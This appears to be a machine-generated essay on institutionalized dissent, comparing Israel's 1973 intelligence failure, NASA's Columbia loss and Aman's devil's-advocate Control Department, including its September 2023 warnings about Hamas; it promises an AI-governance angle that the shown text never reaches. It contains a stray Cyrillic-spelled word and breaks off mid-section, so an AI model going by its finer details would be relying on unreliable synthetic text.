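# Institutionalized dissent after warning failures: Israel's devil's-advocate unit, NASA's technical authority, and the case for an equivalent in AI

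## Two disasters in which someone had given a warning

Institutionalized dissent is any standing office, rule or procedure meant to produce or protect disagreement with an organization's prevailing judgment. Governments and agencies have tended to set these up after disasters, when they learned that someone inside had seen the danger but failed to change the decision. Two of the best-documented examples began this way. Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, or Aman, created an office to argue against its own assessments after the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, NASA gave engineers outside its programs control over technical requirements and gave dissenters a formal way to appeal. Companies that develop AI now face a version of the same problem, because someone has to decide whether an odd episode with an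 AI system was a harmless fault, a known problem or a sign of something worse.

### Israel, October 1973

On October 6, 1973, at about two in the afternoon, Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal and Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and most Israel Defense Forces (IDF) soldiers were at home. Israel had the upper hand on both fronts by the end of the month, but 2,689 Israelis died, according to the IDF Archives' *Agranat Committee*. Early warning mattered because reservists made up about three-quarters of the army's strength, and calling them all up took a day. When the fighting began on the Golan, 177 Israeli tanks faced some 1,400 Syrian ones, according to *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), a summary from the Center for Israel Education (CIE).

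The government appointed a panel of five under the chief justice, Shimon Agranat, to conduct the inquiry. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) put the main blame on Aman's director, Major General Eli Ze'ira, and his head of research, Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev, for their "obdurate adherence" to what Israelis came to call the conception. According to the conception, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force at its airfields, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

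This belief was reasonable when analysts formed it, and it rested on good information. But during 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, settled on a smaller war. He would seize a limited strip of the Sinai under the cover of air defenses Egypt already had, then use the shock to force negotiations. That plan needed no new bombers, but Aman's leaders still reasoned that Egypt would not attack without them, so the troops massing on the canal had to be there for an exercise. By that reasoning, no number of troops could count as evidence of war. Experience seemed to support it. In the spring of 1973 the army had gone on alert against an expected Egyptian attack, Ze'ira had called war unlikely, and no war came.

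The Commission added two further causes. Ze'ira had promised the army that he would always be able to give enough notice for an orderly call-up. The Commission found no grounds for this promise, but the army had built its defense plans on it. And when warning reports piled up in the last days, Ze'ira failed to use extra means of collection that might have settled whether war was coming. By later accounts, these included covert listening devices inside Egypt, which he was reluctant to risk for a war he did not expect, though Ze'ira denied having held them back. If those accounts are right, he believed the conception and so saw little reason to run a test that might have refuted it.

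Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov tracked the positions of Egyptian units as the order-of-battle officer on the intelligence staff of Southern Command, the headquarters facing Egypt. On October 1 he wrote a paper arguing that the deployment along the canal pointed to preparations for war, despite the announced exercise. On October 3 he wrote another, listing features that did not fit an exercise and suggesting that the exercise might be a cover. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, accepted Aman's view. He did not distribute the papers and left their argument out of the command's intelligence report. Aman's leaders learned of the papers only after the war.

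On the day of the second paper, Prime Minister Golda Meir held a consultation about the borders. Shalev told the meeting he thought a joint Egyptian and Syrian war was unlikely, and "none of those present disagreed", according to the fuller English text of the Commission's report, *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974). Meir put the subject on the agenda for the cabinet meeting of Sunday, October 7, but Egypt and Syria attacked on Saturday.

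Like Siman-Tov, the intelligence officers of Northern Command and of the navy had concluded from what they could see that war was coming. Inside Aman's own Research Division, five of the six senior analysts working on Egypt and Syria had by October 5 come to think war certain or highly likely. The ministers and generals who read Aman's reports knew nothing of this. They received a single assessment, which rated war a "low probability". Ze'ira also controlled when they received information. The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe* recounts from declassified files that on the eve of the war he had a warning that Egypt and Syria were poised to attack, and kept it from the government for more than ten hours.

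He could do so because Aman had a monopoly. No other Israeli body evaluated intelligence, so an argument that lost inside Aman had nowhere else to go. The Agranat Commission recommended that Ze'ira, Shalev and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lose their posts, and then turned to the monopoly. The historian Avi Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, lists its five institutional proposals:

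- an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, with a small staff able to make an independent evaluation
- a stronger and independent research department in the Foreign Ministry
- clear rules on who receives raw intelligence
- an evaluation unit inside the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service
- a reorganized Aman, in which researchers with conflicting views would have a proper chance to express them in the assessments sent to other bodies

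The last of these directly addresses the case of the five analysts out of six. It would have done less for Siman-Tov, who was not in the research department. Aman also set up a small unit, the Control Department, to challenge accepted premises. Governments took up the wider program unevenly. Roll finds in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?* that Israel has repeatedly reviewed its intelligence structure after errors but adopted the recommendations only in part.

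In *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, the Israeli columnist Amir Oren (2022) doubts that three or four intelligence assessments in place of one would have led to a better choice. He argues that the Commission went easy on the politicians, who had warnings of their own. King Hussein of Jordan had told Meir in person on September 25 that the Syrian army was in position to attack. In Oren's account, Meir and her defense minister, Moshe Dayan, thought that mobilizing three weeks before an election would be worse than waiting, and were confident that the army could repel any invasion.

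That is true, but Meir did once hear a disagreement directly. At 8:05 on the morning the war began, Ze'ira told her he still doubted that Sadat would attack. Dayan wanted to call up 50,000 to 60,000 reservists, and Elazar asked for about 200,000. By 9:25 she had sided with Elazar. Her decision is some reason to think that an open dispute on October 3 would have been worthwhile, though the comparison is far from clean because the evidence had grown stronger overnight.

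Shlaim argues instead that hindsight led the Commission to focus on the signals that proved true and pay too little attention to the many contrary signs, some of which the Arab states had planted. Any account of a disaster that centers on the person who was right calls for the same caution, because an army that acted on every lieutenant's paper would always be mobilized.

### Columbia, January and February 2003

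Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank and struck the front edge of the left wing, breaching the reinforced carbon panels that protected it from the heat of re-entry. During the shuttle's return on February 1, hot gas entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure from within. All seven astronauts died.

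The shuttle's specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it may have done so on every mission. *Report Volume I* (2003), by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which NASA convened after the loss, traces this history. Among the flights for which pictures existed, one in ten had lost foam from the left bipod ramp, the part that shed the fatal piece. After the first incident, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and that decision became a precedent. NASA then treated each later strike that did no great harm as further evidence that foam strikes were not a серious danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had coined the term "normalization of deviance" for this pattern while studying the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. People come to accept a departure from the design because earlier departures ended well.

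Managers at first classed each loss of bipod foam as an "In-Flight Anomaly". But in October 2002, on mission STS-112, a large piece hit and damaged part of a booster rocket, the biggest foam strike until then, and managers assigned only an "action" item, a lower status. They set the deadline for corrective action after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's. NASA had never tested what bipod foam would do to the front edge of a wing. When investigators fired a piece at a carbon panel in July 2003, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

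Columbia is an awkward case for anyone who expects to find a suppressed warning behind every disaster. Before Challenger, engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the rubber seals that failed. The CAIB found no similar series of memos about foam, and hardly anyone seems to have dissented until Columbia was in orbit.

The dissent came during the flight. On January 17 analysts reviewing launch film saw the strike, but no camera had caught the point of impact clearly. Bob Page, who chaired their group, asked a shuttle manager whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit with its satellites or telescopes. NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team, which agreed on January 21 that it needed such images. Its co-chair, the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha, emailed the request to his own engineering management. A contractor's manager phoned a different official with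 the same request.

Two NASA managers then approached the Defense Department, which began to look into it. On January 22 Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, asked around to find out who had a mandatory requirement for the images. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, found nobody with such a requirement, and cancelled the request. Rocha drafted a protest calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He said afterwards that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

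The team fell back on calculations from a model that engineers had calibrated on far smaller pieces of debris. On January 24 the Mission Management Team heard a summary that left out most of the uncertainty, and accepted that the strike posed no danger to the flight.

The Board judged that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the vehicle was unsafe, rather than requiring the program to show that it was safe. The proof the engineers lacked was the picture that managers had declined to get. The team's position in the hierarchy made things worse. It had the right experts, but it also had a charter that the Board called "fuzzy" and little direct connection to the people running the flight. The Board thought this lack of connection was the most compelling reason for the poor communication. The safety staff, whose job was to provide a check, had stayed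 silent.

It is uncertain whether images would have saved the crew. In a study for the Board, NASA judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, which was already being prepared for its own launch, would have been challenging but feasible if managers had learned of the damage within the first week of the flight. The requests of January 21 therefore came at about the last point when images could have helped.

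### Four ways to build in disagreement

An organization can employ an office whose staff argue against the prevailing assessment because it is their job, whether or not they believe the counterargument. People call this role the devil's advocate, after the official who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. Such an office would have written a memo about foam in 2002, when no engineer was pressing the point. Its weakness is that everyone knows it would have written the memo whether or not its staff thought foam was dangerous.

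A different approach is to give everyone the right to file a minority view and have it circulated. This suits someone like Siman-Tov, who already disagreed and needed a way to get his view past Gedaliah. It doesn't help when nobody dissents, and it doesn't require anyone to act on the views that are circulated.

An organization can go further and give an independent authority the power to withhold approval. In 2002, months before the accident, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed that certifying a shuttle for flight should take "three keys", one of them held by an independent safety office. The manager would then have to convince the keyholder, which puts the burden of proof back on the manager, where it belongs. After the accident, the Board's *Executive Summary* (2003) called for something similar, an independent technical authority with control over requirements and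 waivers. But such a power works only where a decision needs a signature, and neither Ham's decision to leave the wing unphotographed nor Ze'ira's decision to write "low probability" needed one.

Finally, an organization can let someone who loses an argument appeal to a higher level, and let independent analysts run tests that the program has not run. This could have helped the Debris Assessment Team, whose problem was missing data. But appeals take time, and Columbia's flight lasted only sixteen days.

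All four need more than formal independence. After the Challenger disaster, a commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programs. NASA created the office, but the CAIB found that its head never had that authority and that safety work still depended on the programs and field centers for money.

### Five questions to put to a warning

A dissent arrangement is hard to judge by whether the dissenters turned out to be right, because the person deciding cannot know that at the time. It is easier to judge by what happened to the warning:

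1. Did anyone record it?
2. Did it reach the person who was deciding?
3. Did that person answer it with reasons?
4. Did anyone act on it?
5. Did it stay open after nothing went wrong?

Siman-Tov's warning passes the first question but fails the second. He put his view in writing twice, but neither paper got past the level directly above him, so Ze'ira and Meir never saw his argument and could not answer it or act on it. War came three days after the second paper, too soon to test the fifth question. The alert of the previous spring hints at the answer. It ended quietly, which raised Ze'ira's standing, and nobody took the outcome as a reason to ask whether the people who had expected an attack had seen something real. If the Egyptian army had gone home in October, Siman-Tov's papers would probably have counted as another false alarm.

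The imagery requests fared better at first but also failed. Rocha made his in writing, Page in person and the contractor's manager by telephone, but nobody filed a formal requirement, and Rocha never sent the strongest statement of the case. Ham knew that somebody wanted pictures, but the engineers had not told her why they could not assess the wing without them. She stopped work on the requests after part of a day, citing the lack of a mandatory requirement and not addressing the engineering question.

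The older record is more damning on the fifth question. The October 2002 strike was a real warning of a hardware problem, and it injured no one. Managers lowered its classification and let the repair date slip until after two more launches, the second of which was Columbia's.

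## Israel's office for arguing the opposite case

The Control Department began as two officers inside Aman's Research Division whose job was to dispute the Division's assessments. In 1975 Aman's director set out the office's purpose and routine tasks in a document. In 1983 the office was moved out of the Division and placed directly under the director, so its head no longer answered to the people whose work he criticized.

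Israelis often call the office "ipcha mistabra", an Aramaic phrase from Talmudic argument meaning that the contrary is probable. A fictional version may be better known abroad from the zombie film World War Z, in which a Mossad agent explains that when nine of Israel's ten advisers dismiss a danger, the tenth has to argue that it is real. The actual office has no such rule. Its staff decide which assessments to dispute, and much of the skill lies in choosing them.

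The main account of how they work is *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), a Hebrew book by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who all have intelligence backgrounds. (This Siman-Tov is not the lieutenant of 1973.) The authors had access to internal Aman documents, some still classified. Their account is friendly, and Aman's director wrote the introduction and gave them an award, as Kobi Michael (2024) notes in *Intelligence Supervision*, a review for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. But they also admit that many people, including heads of intelligence research bodies, doubt the office's worth.

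### Four rights

Sternberg and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect analysts to find their own blind spots unprompted, because people protect their egos and analysts stake theirs on their intellect. They want someone else inside the organization, close enough to know the work, to look for those blind spots. Because this critic depends on the people he criticizes, he needs protection from them.

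Amos Gilboa, a retired intelligence brigadier whom Sternberg and colleagues interviewed in 2020, credited the office with four rights. Each closes off a way of smothering a warning, and most of those ways had turned up in 1973:

- The staff choose their own subjects. Otherwise the heads of research could steer them toward matters on which nobody minds being corrected.
- They have access to raw intelligence. A reviewer who sees only finished reports depends on what the analysts chose to include, and Southern Command's report had left out Lieutenant Siman-Tov's argument altogether.
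- Nobody else edits their papers. A superior cannot soften a warning or fold it into an agreed text, like the single "low probability" assessment that hid the views of five senior analysts out of six.
- Their papers go to national leaders. A director who rejects an argument cannot then keep it from ministers, as Ze'ira kept back a warning on the eve of the war.

These rights address the first two of the five questions about a warning, whether anyone recorded it and whether it reached the person deciding. They do not oblige anyone to reply, and the right to read raw intelligence does not include the right to order more of it. Even if a Control officer had read every report on the Egyptian army in early October 1973, Ze'ira would still have decided whether to switch on the listening devices.

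### Finding something definite to dispute

*Control in the Information Age*, Clareta Treger's chapter in the same book, describes the traditional work of the Department's staff as mostly reading nearly final assessments of the enemy, to reduce intelligence failures and improve what analysts produce. The staff have spent much less time on the early stages, where analysts select and process information, or on how Aman itself is organized.

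A formal devil's-advocate paper has to open with a short statement of the view it will attack. Sternberg and colleagues found in interviews with former heads of the office that this can be the most important step, because analysts often write too vaguely for a critic to challenge them. Their example is an assessment that the likelihood of war has risen because of the risk of miscalculation. The assessment doesn't give the earlier likelihood or the current one, which could still be low. If war breaks out, the analysts can point out that they said it had become more likely. If it doesn't, they can say that it was never certain, or that their warning changed Israel's behavior and so prevented it. Sometimes a sentence like this reflects a complicated situation, and sometimes it reflects the fear of being wrong.

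The staff can find a specific view to challenge in three ways. They can take it from a written assessment or from a decision-maker who asks them to examine something. If nobody has written the view down clearly, they can reconstruct it from presentations, conversations and meeting summaries. They can also use an argument from newspapers, universities, foreign diplomats or another agency, which sometimes matches what people in Aman believe but haven't written down.

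It may be worth stating the assessment precisely even if nobody accepts the rebuttal. The conception of 1973 was unusually easy to state, and once somebody had written it down, the natural next question was whether Sadat still thought he needed the air power before going to war.

The staff then have to decide whether to dispute the evidence or the framework. Yossi Ben-Ari, a former senior Aman officer, disputed the evidence in a study of the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Aman's leaders held that the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, had deliberately started it. Ben-Ari spent about a month alone in a room going through all the intelligence for proof that Arafat had ordered attacks or set the uprising in motion. He found none and concluded that the claim was unfounded. Sternberg and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the method without endorsing the result,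 since Arafat could have given an order that Israel failed to collect.

Disputing the framework behind an assessment became more natural after Aman changed how it analyzed intelligence. Yosef Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) describes reforms, begun in the late 1990s, that regrouped analysts into nine teams. Each team studied a "system", such as Syria and Lebanon together with the Iranian influence, media and culture that affected them, and its head also shaped what intelligence Israel collected on that system. The reformers wanted analysts to discover secrets and also to help leaders shape events. Such assessments involve choices about what to include and what Israel wants, and a critic can challenge those choices even if every report is accurate. In 1973, when analysts relied on their premise to explain away the troops on the canal, checking the evidence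 alone might have achieved little.

### Four ways of working

In a 2017 article, two officers of the Department distinguished several approaches its staff had developed over the years. Sternberg and colleagues expanded these into four, which differ mainly in how the staff's argument relates to the leading assessment.

| Way of working | Relation to the leading assessment | What the staff write | Direction of reasoning | Main quality needed |
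|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Opposite | A complete thesis | From the general to the particular | Creativity and imagination |
| Shadow assessment | Parallel | A complete thesis | From the particular to the general | Rigor |
| Alternative thinking | Different | A complete thesis | From the general to the particular | Creativity and imagination |
| Peer review | A closer look at the same argument | A set of observations | From the particular to the general | Rigor |

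In a devil's-advocate paper, the staff argue the opposite of the Research Division's assessment. If the division writes that Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer (an example from a book published in 2023), they argue that it does. The dissent is assigned, so they don't have to believe it. They gather every observation and assumption that supports their case and leave out whatever contradicts it, like a lawyer who makes the best case for a client and lets the judge decide.

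The method gives the decision-maker two complete arguments to compare, which a list of caveats would not. Its known weakness is that the staff would have argued the case anyway, but this matters less when such papers are rare. Shmuel Even and Shlomo Kashi, who both ran the office, and Victor Israel explain in *Control through Four Stories*, another chapter of the book, that formal papers of this kind have been fairly unusual among the Department's products and so carry more weight. They add that the Department's head may well believe the thesis, and that if Aman's leaders find it reasonable, something must be wrong with the prevailing assessment and they should re-examine it.

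In a shadow assessment, the staff read the same intelligence as the analysts and write what they really think. If they reach a different conclusion, their dissent is authentic, because nothing required them to disagree. The decision-maker can feel more confident if the two assessments agree, and can concentrate on the points in dispute if they differ. Agreement still deserves some suspicion, because two teams that read the same reports and share the same training can easily make the same mistake. The staff must also know the material almost as well as the specialists do, which makes this the hardest of the four methods for a very small office.

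Alternative thinking means exploring possibilities the analysts haven't considered. The staff look for two kinds of blind spots: facts that people in the organization know but haven't connected, and gaps in their knowledge that nobody has noticed. This mostly produces new research questions. Suppose the analysts are arguing about whether a neighbor will attack this year. A devil's advocate would argue that it will, while someone doing alternative thinking might ask what happens if the neighbor's government falls first.

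Peer review works as it does at an academic journal. The reviewers point out where an argument is strong, weak or unclear. They may mention other possibilities, but they don't have to decide whether the conclusion is wrong. This is probably the easiest kind of criticism for analysts to accept, partly because they can fix a weak paragraph and keep the conclusion.

The nickname therefore describes only part of the job. Heads of the office have used all four approaches, in a mix that depended on the strategic situation and their own preferences. A leader who receives a paper from the Department needs to know which kind it is, because a reversal written to order is weak evidence that the analysts are wrong. A shadow assessment that disagrees with them means that someone read the same files and honestly reached a different view.

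### Unsettling the analysts and keeping their help

The Department's staff also have to decide how to deliver their criticism, and here they face a conflict that no choice of method removes.

One tradition is to rely on surprise. The staff pick up tips in corridors, consult outside experts or retired senior officers, and publish without discussing the findings first. They aim to anger and shake people, on the theory that irritation creates interest and doubt, and that analysts who fear being shown up will do better work. But a small office learns most of what it knows from the people around it, and analysts who feel ambushed can stop inviting its staff to the meetings where they form their assessments. The next paper then comes too late to matter, or misses something everyone at the meeting knew, and the analysts have a good reason to dismiss it.

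The other tradition is cooperative. An intelligence officer can commission a review of his own work, or the staff can set up a mixed team with the analysts, send them interim findings and show them the conclusions before publication. Sternberg and colleagues see an advantage in this, because analysts take the criticism less personally and may adopt it as they go along, so that the office influences the assessment without anyone noticing. The danger is that the analysts will influence the office instead, because the Research Division is far stronger than its critics, existing answers are attractive, and it is unpleasant to say harsh things to people you work with every week.

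The paper recommends that the office cooperate enough to keep working, while clearly marking real disagreements and discussing them seriously. This is sensible, but the office must still judge how much cooperation is enough. The cooperative style also makes the office difficult to evaluate. If an analyst quietly changes a paragraph after a conversation, there is no record of the dispute, and a minister reading the final text sees the same unanimity as in 1973.

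Choosing subjects involves similar trade-offs. If the staff keep returning to one assessment, the analysts stop seeing them as objective. If they specialize in one field, people see them as competent only there. Their criticism carries less weight if they write about everything, but people may forget the office exists if they write rarely. They can also lose their reputation by writing about a field they don't understand. Some heads of the office wanted to review operations, intelligence collection and military planning as well. They struggled to gain legitimacy in those areas, and Sternberg and colleagues think the office should do such work only occasionally, on orders from above.

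### The director's trust

Sternberg and colleagues divide the Department's five decades into four periods. Its ups and downs partly reflected how much importance each Aman director gave it. Michael reports that their main finding about its effectiveness is a "high positive correlation" with the director's trust in the Department's head. The relations among the director, the head of the Control Department and the head of the Research Division matter most.

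This judgment rests on documents and interviews covering a limited number of directors, and the cause could run in either direction. A director who enjoys argument will probably both trust his critic and listen to him, and a critic whose papers have proved useful will earn more trust. Still, the relationship would plausibly matter, because the four rights get a paper written and delivered, but somebody with authority then has to make the analysts discuss it.

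The finding exposes a weakness in the design. The 1983 move freed the office from the Research Division by tying it more closely to the director, but in 1973 the director, Ze'ira, was the problem. A critic who depended on his trust would have had little of it by October, when the criticism mattered most. The office's right to send papers to national leaders protects against such a director, but using it over his objections may damage the relationship the rest of its work depends on.

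Tamir Hayman, a later director, turned the office into a civilian body. This may give the staff some independence, since their promotions don't depend on the officers they criticize, but they still need the same people's trust and may carry less weight with those officers.

An office outside Aman would avoid that dependence, and the Agranat Commission had wanted more than one center of evaluation. But according to the book, control remained weak in the Mossad and in the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, and attempts to set up a joint office for the whole intelligence community failed. The book calls the institution's position paradoxical because it draws its legitimacy from the system it exists to subvert.

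### Can two officers check a whole division?

The office's staff cannot read everything the analysts read and catch their mistakes, and nobody in the debate seems to dispute this. Sternberg and colleagues hold that most self-criticism has to stay with the people who have the authority and professional responsibility for the assessments. They see the office as an extension of the decision-maker's own thinking, meant to remind him to doubt.

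Even and colleagues reply that the objection assumes the wrong aim. In the epilogue they write that the office succeeds when it "encourages competition over the interpretation", whether or not its own assessments are correct. Analysts who expect a challenge have a reason to sharpen their arguments and admit the assumptions behind them. If the small office really were a more accurate forecaster than the Research Division, they add, Aman should close the Division and give its work to the office.

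This is a good answer to the complaint about numbers. Two people could never check ten thousand reports, but they can provoke an argument about a premise, and the conception was a single premise. As a standard for judging the office, though, it is too lenient, because almost any paper can count as encouraging competition, including one that everybody ignored. Even and colleagues themselves return to accuracy as a standard when they argue that the office costs so little that being right a handful of times would justify it. They also look for influence on how senior officers and analysts think, which is a better test but hard to measure. Competition requires at least that the other side answer, and Gilboa's four rights do not oblige it to.

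The staff also need a way to keep returning to a question after the first argument is over. When Kashi ran the office, he kept a file of unresolved issues and reviewed it every month, in one case returning to an issue for more than three years. This satisfies the fifth question, whether a warning stays open when nothing has gone wrong, and takes almost no manpower. But it was his personal habit, so it could end when he left.

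The mismatch in size is getting worse, and Treger warns that the staff are falling further behind the rest of Aman in technical skill and in their ability to get through the material. The right to see raw intelligence was more useful when analysts read the reports themselves. She cites 2010 measurements from one collection organization, which found that its own staff had processed less than 1% of the items in its databases and passed on less than 1% of those to analysts. As algorithms do more of the selecting, a mistake can enter long before anyone writes an assessment, and a reviewer who sees only the nearly finished paper may have no way of noticing it.

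Treger therefore wants the staff to step in earlier, when analysts turn a research question into something a machine can search for, and to examine how Aman works as closely as they examine its view of the enemy. She proposes a network of trusted people to carry out reviews inside their own units, and software that would let a small team search all the data for anomalies. She also describes an experiment by the Dutch military's equivalent office, which collected past forecasts and found that more than 80% had come true. A team's resources made no decisive difference to the quality of its assessments, while the complexity of the question mattered more. Analysts can't use such a count to tell whether the next consensus is wrong, and they can score well by predicting that tomorrow will resemble today. But the count does require them to write forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong.

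## What happened to the office's warnings, from 2000 to October 2023

If the Control Department exists to provoke argument, its successes should be assessments that analysts reopened and decisions that leaders changed. Outsiders can rarely see either, as three surprises from the 2000s illustrate.

In May 2000 Israel withdrew its army from southern Lebanon. Its planners had to judge whether Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought the occupation, would keep attacking across the border. Hezbollah abducted three Israeli soldiers that October, but full-scale war didn't come until 2006, so optimists and pessimists could both claim to have been right. Nobody could have scored a dissenting forecast unless it specified what kind of attack to expect and when.

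In January 2006 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, won 74 of the 132 seats in the Palestinian parliament, although opinion polls had put its rival Fatah ahead. A correct forecast was most useful to Israeli ministers while they were still deciding whether to allow voting in East Jerusalem.

On July 14, 2006, two days into the war with Hezbollah, a C-802 anti-ship missile hit the Israeli navy's corvette Hanit off Beirut and killed four sailors. The crew had not switched on the ship's automatic missile defenses, because the navy didn't believe Hezbollah had such a weapon. Switching them on would have had very little downside, so even a suspicion that Hezbollah had the missile would have been reason enough to do it.

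These outcomes don't show what the office had argued beforehand. Its staff may have missed the danger like everyone else, or they may have described it to people who didn't listen. Determining which happened, and answering the five questions about any warning, requires the paper, its date, the names of its recipients and some record of what they did next. Much of this is public for the warnings of September 2023.

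### Aman's view of Hamas

Hamas attacked from Gaza early on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. Kuperwasser (2025), in *The "Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure of October 7*, reconstructs the belief that had kept Israel from expecting the attack. He criticizes Aman as a former head of its Research Division.

Aman believed that the fighting of May 2021 had left Hamas weak and deterred, and that a new barrier had deprived it of its attack tunnels. Aman also thought that Hamas wanted to improve life in Gaza to secure its own rule, and that any attack would be small. Kuperwasser writes that Hamas in fact saw the 2021 fighting as an achievement and was building a force for a surprise invasion.

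Israel had obtained the invasion plan in 2022 and called it Jericho Wall. On September 12, 2023, Hamas rehearsed the operation in a large exercise, which it had held each December for the previous three years. The head of the Research Division did not know about Jericho Wall. The intelligence officers of Southern Command and the Gaza Division knew about it, but on the night of the attack they either gave it no weight or forgot it.

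The Agranat Commission wanted several bodies to assess intelligence. By 2023 at least five had some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza: the intelligence staffs of the Gaza Division and Southern Command, the Research Division, and two parts of the Shin Bet. They used similar information and methods, and all five reached the same wrong conclusion.

Aman had also let older safeguards lapse. It once kept a list of enemy actions that required it to issue a warning, even if someone had an innocent explanation for them, and its Research Division held a daily discussion of warning. To Kuperwasser's knowledge, both had fallen out of use long before 2023. In a chapter published by Maarachot, the Israeli military's publishing house, Ofer Guterman, David Siman-Tov and Ehud Eiran argue that, over decades, Aman stopped organizing its work around warning of war. Without the list, anyone who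 wanted to dispute the consensus in 2023 had no agreed threshold to point to and had to win a general argument about what Hamas wanted.

Aman's leaders were willing to warn politicians about fronts other than Gaza. The head of the Research Division, Brigadier General Amit Saar, sent letters warning that Iran and its allies saw Israel's internal political conflict as weakness and might act on it. Kuperwasser notes that the letters mentioned Lebanon and the West Bank but not Gaza.

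### Four warnings in seven days

The head of the Control Department warned about Gaza several times in September 2023. He described his efforts in a letter that Israel's Channel 12 reported on in early 2024. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarizes the letter. He circulated notes on September 21 and 26, and on the 26th he also gave the warning in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment session. The next day he repeated it at a weekly debate in front of Aman's director, Major General Aharon Haliva.

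He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel because it saw its strategic position changing. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. His argument directly challenged the premise that Hamas wanted quiet. It also explained why Hamas might no longer want quiet even if it had a year earlier. Aman had needed this kind of argument about Sadat in 1973.

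The warning gave no date more specific than "soon." "Confrontation" could have meant rockets, a kidnapping or an invasion, and the published summary gives no scale or method. The reasons in it are diplomatic and might have been drawn from newspapers. They don't include Jericho Wall or the exercise of September 12.

The prevailing view in Aman was that Hamas did not want a war and could not mount a big attack. The note, as reported, challenged only the first belief. A commander whom it fully persuaded could still have believed a big attack was beyond Hamas's ability, and prepared for a few days of rocket fire.

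The gap may have come from the office's position. Before the reforms that followed the attack, its authority covered only the Research Division's assessments. The officers who knew the invasion plan served outside the Division, and the Division's head did not know it. The office had the right to read raw intelligence, but that right was useful only if someone knew what to look for.

According to The Times of Israel, the officer stressed in writing that both notes had gone to every senior military and political leader with a say in the matter. If so, they got much further than Lieutenant Siman-Tov's papers had in 1973. The newspaper's account mentions no reply to either note and no response from Haliva at the debate.

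### How good is the evidence?

Kuperwasser's chapter came out in 2025, well after the Channel 12 report, but he writes that it isn't known whether the Control Department published a dissenting view of Hamas's intentions. He adds that if it did, the view influenced nobody.

These statements conflict, and neither source settles the matter alone. The officer wrote his letter on December 3, 2023, eight weeks after the attack, when everyone in Aman had a strong interest in having been right. He chose which of his statements to recall, and his summary may be more forceful than the original notes. The public knows the letter only through a broadcaster's quotations.

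On the other hand, he gave dates and occasions, and said the two notes went to the whole military and political leadership. If he had invented them, any of the recipients could have exposed him. Kuperwasser doesn't dispute these details or mention the report. His sentence seems to state what he regarded as established, and he offers no evidence that the office stayed silent.

The officer therefore probably gave the warnings, and they probably contained the central claim he described. It remains uncertain how firmly he stated that claim and how many people on the distribution list read the warnings. Neither account names anyone who changed his mind, which is the most important point for judging the arrangement.

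It is also unclear whether the officer believed what he argued in these notes. He called his argument a thesis and his "central claim", which suggests that he did, but a devil's advocate assigned to argue the opposite view would use the same words. Kuperwasser thinks the office had lost influence over the years mainly because people knew that the opposite assessment it presented did not necessarily reflect its own opinion. If the officer did believe his argument, readers may have assumed it was assigned and discounted it.

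### The analysts review themselves

At about the same time, Major General Yaron Finkelman, who had more power, asked the same question. According to Kuperwasser, Finkelman asked Aman about two weeks before October 7 to look again at its assessment of Hamas in Gaza. He had taken over Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza front, less than a hundred days before the attack.

This would have been around September 23, between the office's two notes. The first note may have prompted the request, though Kuperwasser doesn't connect them. Either way, a senior commander wanted a reassessment while the office was arguing that the original assessment was wrong.

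Aman gave the job to the head of the Palestinian section of the Research Division, which was responsible for the assessment. He concluded that there was no reason to change it and that Hamas was not interested in escalation.

Kuperwasser presents the September 2023 request as already published, but the source in his footnote is too early to cover it: the history of the Control Department by Sternberg and colleagues, which he dates to 2022. The story depends on his word and on an earlier report that he doesn't identify, so it deserves less confidence than his general account of how the office worked.

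If this account is accurate, it is the most telling episode of the month. The section head probably knew more about Hamas than anyone in the Control Department, and it would have been reasonable to ask his opinion. But he had to decide whether he and his staff had been mistaken. Aman could have asked him to defend the assessment and the Control Department to argue against it, then sent Finkelman both. Instead Finkelman got one answer, which carried the authority of a fresh review.

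A review like this can leave an organization worse off than no review. Finkelman had doubts about an assessment that had not changed for some time, and after the review he could reasonably believe that Aman had examined those doubts and rejected them.

### "Unanimous"

It took ten days to learn whether this warning had been left unresolved, which usually takes months or years. The officer spoke in front of Haliva on September 27, and on the night of October 6 Israel began to pick up signs of unusual activity in Gaza.

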